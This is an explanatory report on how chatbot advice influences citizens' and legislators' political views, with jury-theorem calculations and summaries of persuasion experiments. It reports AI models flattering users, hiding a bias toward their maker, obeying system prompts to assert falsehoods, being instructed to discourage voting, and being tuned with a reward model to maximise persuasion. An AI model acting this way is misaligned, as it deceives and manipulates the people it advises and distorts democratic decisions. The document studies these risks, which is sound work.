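# How advice from large language models shapes deliberation and representatives' views

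## Language models as political advisers: routes of influence and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer questions and write on request. People use LLMs through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Voters ask chatbots which party suits them. Legislators, ministers and city officials ask them about policy, and some of the chatbots' wording ends up in speeches and bills. An LLM is a machine adviser when someone who has to form a political opinion or make a public decision consults it. That person may be a citizen, an appointed official or a representative (someone elected to decide for others, such as a member of parliament or a city councillor). Most experiments on machine advice have been done with citizens, and the results may not apply to representatives, who have staff, a party, and a public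 record to defend.

### How an LLM comes to answer as it does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build an LLM in stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, people judge the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer.

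Models can acquire political leanings in pre-training or post-training. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) reviewed early work and reported that models fresh from pre-training reflected both conservative and liberal views. After certain kinds of post-training, models tended to pick libertarian and progressive answers on multiple-choice tests. They warned against reading much into such tests, because the tests force models to choose an answer, and the same models often gave balanced replies when users asked questions in their own words.

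A provider can also steer a finished model with a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally do not see. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* states that the company's Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation. The prompt for one model, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), includes a passage on even-handedness, with instructions to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and to close any persuasive piece with opposing views or disputes over the facts. A provider can change such a passage in minutes without retraining the model, and one with other aims could write the opposite instructions.

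### Advice, persuasion and deliberation

Advice is help that someone asks for with a decision they will make themselves. Persuasion is an attempt to move someone towards a position that the persuader, or whoever instructs it, has already chosen. Persuasion is overt when it openly argues for one side, and covert when the arguments are worked into a conversation about something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes rational persuasion, which works through honest argument, from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons and weigh them before deciding. A chatbot's advice enters deliberation when a participant repeats it, and the others may not know where the argument came from.

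Users who ask a language model for advice can receive persuasion. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy, to six models. They first forced each model to choose a side. When they then asked for the best argument for one side or the other, all six models argued for either side at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own choice. The models differed more when a prompt expressed a leaning and asked for help thinking the question through. On policy questions, three models mostly followed the user's leaning, and one, Grok 4.6, pushed towards its own choice. The other two reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. Across all subjects, 85 percent of the replies that one-sidedly criticised the user's position stated no view as the model's own. Other LLMs scored the replies and no human users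 took part, so the study describes the advice but does not measure its effect on readers.

### Six routes to a distorted judgement

The most obvious way an LLM can influence a political view is by stating something false. LLMs still hallucinate, meaning they present false claims as fact, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems cannot reliably avoid this. For example, a councillor might ask how a congestion charge affected a neighbouring city, and the chatbot might cite a 30 percent fall in traffic from a study that does not exist. Anyone who looks for the study can at least discover this kind of error.

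Selection and framing are harder to catch, since every sentence may be true. A member of parliament who asks about rent control might receive four sound studies showing that it reduces building and none of the equally sound ones showing that it keeps tenants in their homes. Pradhan and colleagues found that replies contained one-sided criticism of the user's position 46 percent of the time when the model had chosen the opposite position, and 16 percent when it had chosen the same one. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an earlier edition of OpenAI's behaviour guidelines prohibited steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives.

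A slant is a consistent lean towards one political side, and it can come from the builder's training or from an instruction. For example, a budget committee might ask for three ways to close a deficit and get three spending cuts because the provider's system prompt favours low taxes. Petr Špecián, who has proposed LLMs as advisers to assemblies, uses the term "value imposition" for the entry of an outsider's values into a community's decision. These values need not be party-political. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop while mentioning a possible investment. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, their maker, than when it was in OpenAI, and their answers rarely disclosed the bias. GPT models showed no such difference. The researchers caution that the biases they found are often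 small, and that they developed most of their tests on Claude first.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats a commitment never to intentionally use system prompts to compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment does not cover an assistant that a parliament buys from a contractor who writes the system prompt. The model may also comply with a prompt that compromises its objectivity. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than its recent predecessors with system prompts that called for claims it knew to be false.

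Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. If a minister tells a chatbot that she is inclined to privatise a port, it gives her the case for selling, while her sceptical colleague gets the case against. Summerfield and colleagues trace this tendency to post-training, in which human raters tend to reward replies that echo their own sentiments. This can do harm even if neither politician changes sides, because both may go into the meeting more confident but no better informed.

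The sources a model retrieves also shape its advice. Many chatbots search the web or consult a database before answering, and they can give bad advice by accurately summarizing a bad page. For instance, an aide who asks about a pesticide ban might receive an accurate summary of a page that the manufacturers' lobby wrote. Legislators are especially exposed because many of their questions concern bills and figures newer than the model's training data. Claude Fable 5.1 has reliable knowledge only up to the end of June 2026, and its system prompt directs users to web search for anything later. Anthropic does not publish the prompts it uses when search is on, so outsiders have little information about how the model is instructed in those cases. There is little direct evidence on how much retrieved sources distort political advice.

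The last case is the common adviser, where many members of the same body consult one model or several similar ones. Nine members of a planning committee might each ask the same chatbot about flood risk and receive the same outdated map, leaving nobody with a different figure to raise in objection. If each member independently judges a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten, a majority is wrong about once in 1,100 votes, but if all nine follow one adviser with that same error rate, the majority is wrong one time in ten. Real colleagues are never fully independent and seldom follow advice blindly, so their actual error rate lies somewhere between the two. The general public is a larger group still, and Summerfield and colleagues argue that even weak biases could noticeably shift the distribution of political beliefs if enough citizens rely on the same few models.

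### What advice can improve

Without a language model, a representative would often have no adviser. A councillor in a small town has no research service, and a legislator may have one evening to read a long bill. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (Aoki, 2024) surveys work in which LLMs save time. In one study, people and a model together sorted US Congress bills by policy area with up to 83 percent accuracy. Another study examined a question-answering bot for marine policy, which made expertise more accessible to countries with few resources but also often favoured the perspectives of developed countries.

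Advice can also improve understanding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,190 people in which three rounds of conversation with an LLM lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an effect still present two months later. A change of opinion therefore doesn't prove that advice has distorted someone's views. To tell good changes from bad ones, researchers need a further standard, such as the accuracy of the claims or the views people reach after a balanced briefing.

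### Measuring a change of opinion

In the usual experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they talk with a chatbot. Because opinions also drift for other reasons, researchers randomly assign participants either to discuss the policy with the chatbot or to join a control group. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups similar in age, party and stubbornness, so a later difference between their averages can be attributed to the assignment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so that merely spending time with a chatbot could not explain the result. The analysis also adjusted for each participant's initial opinion.

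A gap in points means little until one knows how widely people's answers vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. Take five people in a control group who rate a congestion charge at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. Their average is 50, and their distances from it are 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30. Squaring these distances gives 900, 100, 0, 100 and 900, which average 400, and the square root of 400 is 20. The SD is 20 points. (With small samples researchers use a slightly different divisor; with thousands of people it makes no difference.) If the group that discussed the charge with a chatbot averages 54, the effect is 4 points, and

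4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD.

If the answers followed a bell curve, the average member of the advised group would then score higher than about 58 percent of the control group. If opinions had varied less, with an SD of 8, the same 4 points would have been half an SD. Dividing by the SD also lets readers compare studies that used different scales. For a sense of size, Aoki cites experiments in which AI-written messages raised support for policies by 2 to 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

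When the outcome is an act, effects are measured in percentage points, which differ from points on an opinion scale. A rise of 10 percentage points in petition signing means that 10 more people in every hundred signed. An average shift of 4 points on an opinion scale could come from everyone moving by 4 points or from one person in ten moving by 40. Sycophancy can leave the average unchanged. If a chatbot moves an opponent from 30 to 25 and a supporter from 70 to 75, the mean stays the same but the two are further apart.

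Many researchers now preregister their experiments by filing a public plan of their hypotheses, sample and analysis before they collect data. This keeps them from measuring a dozen outcomes and reporting only the one that happened to change.

On its own, even a well-run experiment that randomly assigns people to chatbots shows only the effect of being assigned to a particular chatbot. Estimating the effect of what was said, such as the rudeness each person met or a particular argument, requires further assumptions. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so their conversations differ for reasons that probably also affect their political attitudes.

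### Opinions, votes and laws

Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change their political behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Chatbots instructed to persuade raised the signing of real petitions by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a control group that had a neutral chat. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was close to zero (0.05). Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Participants were paid to take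 part and signing a petition takes little effort, so the results are weaker evidence about more demanding political acts. Still, they are a good reason not to estimate changes in votes from changes in opinion.

A chatbot's influence on votes is hard to measure. Citizens' ballots are secret, so experimenters mostly rely on how people say they intend to vote. Representatives' votes are often public, but party instructions and bargains also shape them, and researchers can't observe how a representative would have voted without the chatbot.

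A chatbot can influence a law without changing anyone's opinion, for example when an aide asks it for a clause, pastes the reply into a draft, and the chamber passes it. Researchers can use chat logs and successive drafts to trace where a sentence came from, but without a control group they can't tell what the aide would have written alone. Using a chatbot's wording may also change the writer's own views. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their own beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30 percent noticed the slant.

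## A proposal to let language models advise assemblies in place of human experts

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024), a philosopher in Prague, asks whether LLMs could replace the human experts who advise democratic assemblies, and cautiously answers yes. This would give LLMs an official role in lawmaking, whereas an aide can now paste a chatbot's clause into a draft bill without anyone having decided that LLMs should be used. The article makes a conceptual argument and contains no experiment.

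Špecián imagines several hundred elected representatives of ordinary competence who face a complex problem, such as drafting a new regulation. They consult experts, deliberate, and then decide by majority vote. In his proposal, LLMs replace the experts, but humans still do all the arguing and voting. He sets aside general elections and mixed teams of experts and LLMs, although he accepts that mixed teams may for a time do better than either alone. A real parliament would probably start with a mixed team, so the choice he examines is starker than the one most assemblies face.

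### Availability and accessibility

Špecián uses "availability" to mean how easily a representative can get expertise. Most countries are short of experts in most fields, and someone has to find, book and pay the ones who exist. Academics also advance their careers more by publishing than by public service. A hearing or written report has to serve the whole committee, whereas an LLM answers immediately and can hold 300 separate conversations at the same time.

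Accessibility is how well a layperson can use the available expertise. A representative has to understand the expert, steer the conversation towards what matters for the decision, and combine advice from several disciplines. A law on AI, for instance, draws on computer science, economics and law, and few people know all three. Experts often forget how much their listeners don't know, and the need to please colleagues, funders and the public can influence their testimony. An LLM can explain a technical paper in everyday words, answer repeated follow-up questions, and move between fields. It has no career to protect, but Špecián warns that thinking its output is value-neutral would be a severe error.

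The argument that language models are more available than human experts is strong, especially for small assemblies and poor countries. Being able to steer the adviser is a more doubtful benefit, because a representative can unknowingly steer it towards the answer she already favours. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, three of the six models mostly followed the user's leaning on policy questions. A human expert with a reputation at stake has some reason to resist this pressure.

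### Why values rank above hallucinations

Špecián treats hallucination as the lesser danger. He expected engineers to reduce it, as they had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and colleagues to catch much of what remained. Drawing on the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, he also argues that accuracy is only part of what makes good advice, so a problem would remain even if models never stated a falsehood. An adviser has to decide which findings come first, how to frame them and what to leave out. If a committee asks about closing a coal plant, one accurate summary might open with 400 lost jobs and another with the deaths that cleaner air would prevent. Each order reflects a judgement about what matters most, which a reader may mistake for a plain statement of the facts.

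Through such judgements, a model's builders can impose their values on an assembly while appearing to provide a purely technical service. This is a particular threat to an assembly because its job is to weigh rival values. If the model has already ranked jobs against clean air, the members debate a question that someone unelected has partly answered. Refusing to take sides doesn't solve the problem, since neutrality is also a choice. Summerfield and colleagues mention complaints that models treat aggressor and victim alike by declining to take sides on the war in Ukraine.

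In a conference talk, *Democratizing Expertise*, Špecián acknowledges that the influence of the private companies that own the most capable models could corrupt the democratic process. He replies that if the technology is hard to control, its owners will struggle to control it too, and their lapses can let ordinary users reach abilities the owners meant to withhold. If control improves, an assembly will be better able to shape a model to its own needs. But a poorly controlled model still has values, even if they are accidental. And better control benefits whoever trains the model and writes its system prompt, so the assembly benefits only if it has secured that power for itself.

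### The jury theorem and the common adviser

Špecián relies on the two later stages, deliberation and voting, to contain bad advice. Members have to give reasons when they deliberate, so colleagues can challenge an invented study or an unstated value judgement. He argues that the remaining errors are more likely to be random than systematic, and random errors tend to cancel out when the assembly votes.

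The second step rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its conditions. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The members' errors are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't make another more likely to be wrong. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

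If 101 members vote independently and each is right with probability 0.6, an average of 60.6 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 votes. A correct majority needs 51 votes, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

Now give all of them the same adviser, who is right 80 percent of the time. Each member follows the adviser with probability 0.5 and otherwise relies on her own judgement, which is still right with probability 0.6. Her chance of voting correctly is

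0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 when the adviser is right, and

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 when the adviser is wrong.

Over many votes she is right 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70 of the time, so the advice has made her a better judge, but it has made the assembly a worse one. When the adviser is right, about 81 members vote correctly and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the adviser is wrong, only about 30 do, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The majority is therefore wrong in about one vote in five, as often as the adviser, compared with one in 50 before the advice.

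The loss comes entirely from members sharing an adviser. If every member had a separate adviser, equally good and independent of the others, each would still be right 70 percent of the time, but the majority would be wrong less than once in 50,000 votes.

If each member follows the adviser with probability *r*, then when the adviser is wrong, a member votes correctly with probability (1 − *r*) × 0.6. This falls below one half once *r* exceeds one sixth. Above that threshold, the expected majority is wrong whenever the adviser is, even if well under half the members follow the advice.

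| Chance that a member follows the adviser | One member right | Majority right | Majority right when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 62% | 96% | 79% |
| 1 in 6 | 63% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 in 4 | 65% | 83% | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% | 80% | almost never |

A larger assembly would not help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a theorem about voters who share a common influence. As their number grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the influence leaves each voter more likely to be wrong than right. In the example with half reliance, that probability is 20 percent, the rate at which the adviser errs.

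Statisticians have studied examples of this type since the 1980s under the name "opinion leader". One limit on what this example shows about LLMs is that the assembly's members start out competent. If each member alone were right less than about 54 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 members would be right less than 80 percent of the time, and relying heavily on the adviser would improve the assembly's decisions. Assemblies that lack expertise, the ones Špecián most wants to help, may be in that position on technical questions.

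The other limit is that today's representatives are not independent either, because a human expert who testifies before the whole chamber is also a common adviser. Špecián argues in favour of LLMs that hearings and reports address everyone at once and can harden party lines, whereas a private session with a chatbot lets each member start from her own experience and questions. That may well reduce groupthink. But members who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if they draw on the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, show that what it means for opinions to be independent depends on the whole network of influences behind them, including evidence that everyone sees. If three hundred members consult the same model privately, that model is still a common influence on them all. Its answers may vary from member to member, but the variation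 adds no information if it comes from flattering each of them.

### What deliberation catches

If voting can't remove a shared error, members have to catch it in deliberation. But discussion is probably best at catching errors that only some members have made. When a councillor quotes an invented traffic figure, a colleague who has the real one can correct it. If the same chatbot gave both of them the invented figure, each will seem to confirm the other. *Jury Theorems* describes deliberation as the sharing of sources, from which a group gains little when its members already use the same ones. Špecián expects the errors that survive discussion to be mostly random, but they may instead be mostly shared.

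People aren't good at noticing a bad adviser on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an LLM. One version of the model always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, this model persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a model that was always right. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent. The 48 percent is nearly three times the one-in-six threshold, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the experimental model deliberately argued for a falsehood. Legislators seldom get quick feedback; the effects of a pension reform, for example, may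 take 20 years to appear.

Results are better in other settings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an AI tool to check court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They caught most of the tool's mistakes and generally did better than either the tool or unassisted people. They were checking specific legal requirements, which is easier than judging a forecast about rents. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on quiz teams that had a correct answer before they saw any advice. AI advice misled them only 1.7 percent of the time, but the rate rose above 10 percent when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

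Some direct evidence also supports the idea that colleagues help. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw second opinions from human peers relied less on an AI model's wrong recommendations, even when the peers agreed with the model. However, peers who wrongly disagreed with the model also made people rely less on its correct recommendations. None of these studies involved legislators or had a group debate a policy.

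Voting offers no protection against slant in a model's advice. The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and many political questions are about what people want. If a model nudges 300 members towards lower taxes, the nudges all go in the same direction, so they add up in the vote instead of cancelling out. Value imposition, the danger Špecián puts first, is a systematic influence of this kind, so his defence against it depends on deliberation and the extra safeguards he proposes.

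### Whether different models make the same mistakes

One of those safeguards is to consult several LLMs from different developers and compare their answers. Špecián expects the models to agree on accurate information and differ where it is false. That would be right if models erred independently, and much research now measures how far they do.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched one third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models'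 mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this similarity into a number of voters. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts that into an equivalent number of independent voters:

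9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. On the items where all nine agreed, they were still wrong about one time in eleven. (The same formula values the 101 members who half rely on a common adviser at about five independent voters.)

Predictions are closer to the work of a parliament. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual range among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimated that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters on calls about share prices. Spiro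 also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people on a forecasting website after ChatGPT appeared. He found none that he could distinguish from ordinary learning, but the test was too weak to rule out a small effect, and those forecasters were more accurate than the models to begin with.

Different models sometimes invent the same facts. Coding models sometimes make up the names of software modules, and in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), 55 percent of the invented module names came from more than one model. For other kinds of invention the figure was 25 percent, which is closer to what Špecián expected. In *HalluScore* (2026), many models hallucinated on the same hard questions, while stronger models such as GPT-5 failed less often and in more distinct ways. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues, who measured something different. A strong model fails on fewer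 questions, so its failures overlap less with other models' failures, but when two strong models do fail together, they may still give the same wrong answer.

Asking one model the same question several times is a weaker check. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes "ghost" hallucinations, false answers that a consistency test misses because the model repeats them each time. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, similarly conclude that current detection methods measure whether an answer is consistent, not whether it is correct.

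Some of the similarity may come from the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models sometimes agreed on an answer that was marked wrong because the test was faulty. Multiple-choice questions also differ from open advice. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues criticise an influential finding that models write nearly the same things in response to open-ended requests. They attribute much of the measured similarity to the models answering the same request, though some similarity remained after they accounted for this.

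Comparing models does work for some purposes. On the reasoning problems in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement across models was the best available way to pick the right answer from 12 candidates, though shared errors limited its accuracy. A legislator who puts a question to three models will catch many errors that only one of them makes. She should be more cautious about treating their agreement as proof, or their disagreement as a sign that something has gone wrong. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers were each right 90 percent of the time, their majority would almost never be wrong, yet at least two would dissent on 61 percent of questions.

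### Public control, training and organised dissent

Špecián's main remedy for value imposition is a custom model. An assembly could require developers to train the model on legislative records and writings about deliberative democracy, under ground rules approved by citizens or their representatives. He points to early experiments in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic sought public input on how models should behave, but he wants an approach that depends less on corporate goodwill.

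This remedy addresses the source of the imposed values, but it creates two other problems. First, somebody has to approve the ground rules, and if the governing majority does, the opposition will get its advice from a model that its opponents shaped. Old legislative records would also teach the model the priorities of past majorities. Second, having every member trust one official adviser makes shared factual errors more dangerous. An assembly could commission several models and let the government and opposition each set the rules for one, but this would cost more.

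Špecián would also train representatives to write good queries and judge the replies. Jones and colleagues found that participants learned to discount a bad adviser only when they found out the correct answers. A course could therefore have members question a chatbot about past bills whose effects are now known, and then show them where it went wrong. It could also teach them to say when they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped saying so. They grew more confident and less accurate, although paying them for accuracy partly corrected this.

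The last group of remedies sets models against each other. In a debate, two LLMs criticize each other's arguments and the representatives judge. This should help when one model leaves out evidence that the other can supply. It is less promising when both miss the same evidence, or when the models are meant to agree. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof that majority voting among LLMs can lock in wrong answers when their errors are highly correlated. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some small models came to agree confidently on false claims after exchanging views in groups. This result may not hold for the largest models.

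Špecián thinks debate is still too close to treating advice as only a matter of accuracy. He prefers Pamuk's idea that expert bodies should publish dissenting opinions alongside their recommendations. An LLM could write the dissent, setting out the weaknesses of the main advice and the value judgements behind it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) offers some evidence on how readers would react. In the study, 348 people made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five simulated AI advisers. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

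Requiring the model to write a dissent looks like the most useful remedy for value imposition, and it takes little effort. The models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side of a contested question at nearly full strength when asked. A required dissent would at least show the coal committee that it had a choice between two orderings. The model would still choose which dissent to write, so the assembly would do better to let its own minority ask for one.

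### What has changed since 2024

Špecián wrote when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and he deliberately assumed little further progress. He assumed that LLMs could pass on human expertise but could not do research of their own. Models have since produced original results, most visibly in mathematics. He also thought future models would probably be able to search the literature well, and many chatbots now search the web before they answer. His argument that LLM advice is available and accessible is stronger today than when he made it. He expected hallucinations to become less common. They still occur, and may be harder for a lay member to spot in a long, well-sourced reply.

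More accurate advisers would also change the result of the worked example, in which the assembly is right 98 percent of the time on its own. With half reliance, the majority is right about as often as the adviser, so an adviser who is right 95 percent of the time makes the assembly slightly less accurate, and one who is right 99 percent of the time makes it more accurate. On factual questions, better models could eventually outweigh the harm of sharing an adviser, even if every model makes the same remaining errors.

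None of this affects the argument about values. A model with far more information about coal plants still has to put either the jobs or the deaths first, and measuring its accuracy cannot settle which. Greater ability may even make the problem worse, because members who find an adviser reliable on facts have less reason to question the order in which it presents them.

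## Chatbots told to change voters' minds: experiments in three elections and on 707 issues

Value imposition, the danger that Špecián ranks first, is serious only if an LLM can change people's political views. Two studies published in December 2025 measured how much chatbots can do so when instructed to. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that campaigned for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues in the United Kingdom. The participants in both studies were ordinary citizens, and the persuasion was overt. The results therefore show what a machine adviser could achieve if its provider had it argue openly for a particular outcome. A subtler slant might have less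 effect, or it might have more because people would be less on their guard.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then explained why a particular policy issue or personal quality in a candidate mattered to them. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Its system prompt contained the person's preference and chosen topic, along with instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, people rated their preference again.

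The experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland followed the same plan. In Canada the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The researchers also told some of these chatbots to avoid specific facts. The table shows the gaps in points on scales of 0 to 100.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference between the two groups | Same gap when chatbots avoided facts | Accuracy lead of the left-leaning candidate's chatbot |
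|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | about 2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | about 6 |

These election experiments had no neutral control group, so each gap in preference combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. If the two chatbots in the Canadian experiment were equally effective, each moved people by about 5 points. The share of people who said they intended to vote for the chatbot's candidate also rose after the conversation, by 5.0 percentage points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre, compared with 2.1 for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

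People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved the most, but they also had the most room to move. In the United States, the gap was roughly 4 points in conversations about policy and 2 in those about character.

The American chatbots were also instructed to encourage voting among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate and to discourage it among those who supported the other candidate, for example by arguing that one vote would make no difference. Encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100, but discouragement had no detectable effect.

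The largest shifts came on a less familiar subject, in an experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts on a ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents talked either with a chatbot that argued for a yes vote or, as a control, with one that argued that cats are better than dogs. Those who heard the case for yes ended up 14.8 points more favourable than the control group. Strong supporters who heard the case for no moved 5.6 points towards it. Among people with less extreme views, those who talked with the yes chatbot ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked with the no chatbot. These estimates are imprecise because the groups were small. For the 99 strong opponents, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

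Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect in the US was small because people had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The psychedelics result fits this explanation, though the experiments did not test it. If they are right, advice from chatbots will have the most influence on obscure questions, which are much of what councils and parliamentary committees deal with.

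### What remained after a month

More than a month later, the researchers contacted the American participants again, and 84 percent responded. For every point that a person's preference had shifted immediately after the conversation, about a third of a point remained. If everyone who didn't respond had returned to their original view, the figure would be a quarter of a point.

That calculation uses individuals' answers, which may change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A more direct test compares the two groups again. About a quarter of the original gap in preference remained, but a difference that small could have arisen by chance. The researchers' simulations show that this test often misses a real effect once it has shrunk, so the result is inconclusive. The British study has firmer evidence of a lasting effect. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of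 the immediate effect remained.

### Which changes make a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments produced 76,977 sets of responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The larger figure appears as the number of participants in the paper and in some accounts of it.

Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100 and then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The control group had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message written by GPT-4o.

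The researchers then varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. The table shows the average gains from these changes. The starting effect is how far the chatbot moved opinion without the change.

| Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) | Gain in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) | 15 |
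| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 41 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had given them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained in different and undisclosed ways, scale made no reliable difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 is probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power, the usual measure of scale. An update could therefore make a commercial model that an assembly relies on considerably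 more persuasive, without anyone having announced the change.

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations brought no significant gain. The other method used a second model, called a reward model, trained to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. The study's headline figure for post-training is a maximum gain of 51 percent, but the average gain for open models was about a third. With a reward model, a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and avoid the large providers' safeguards.

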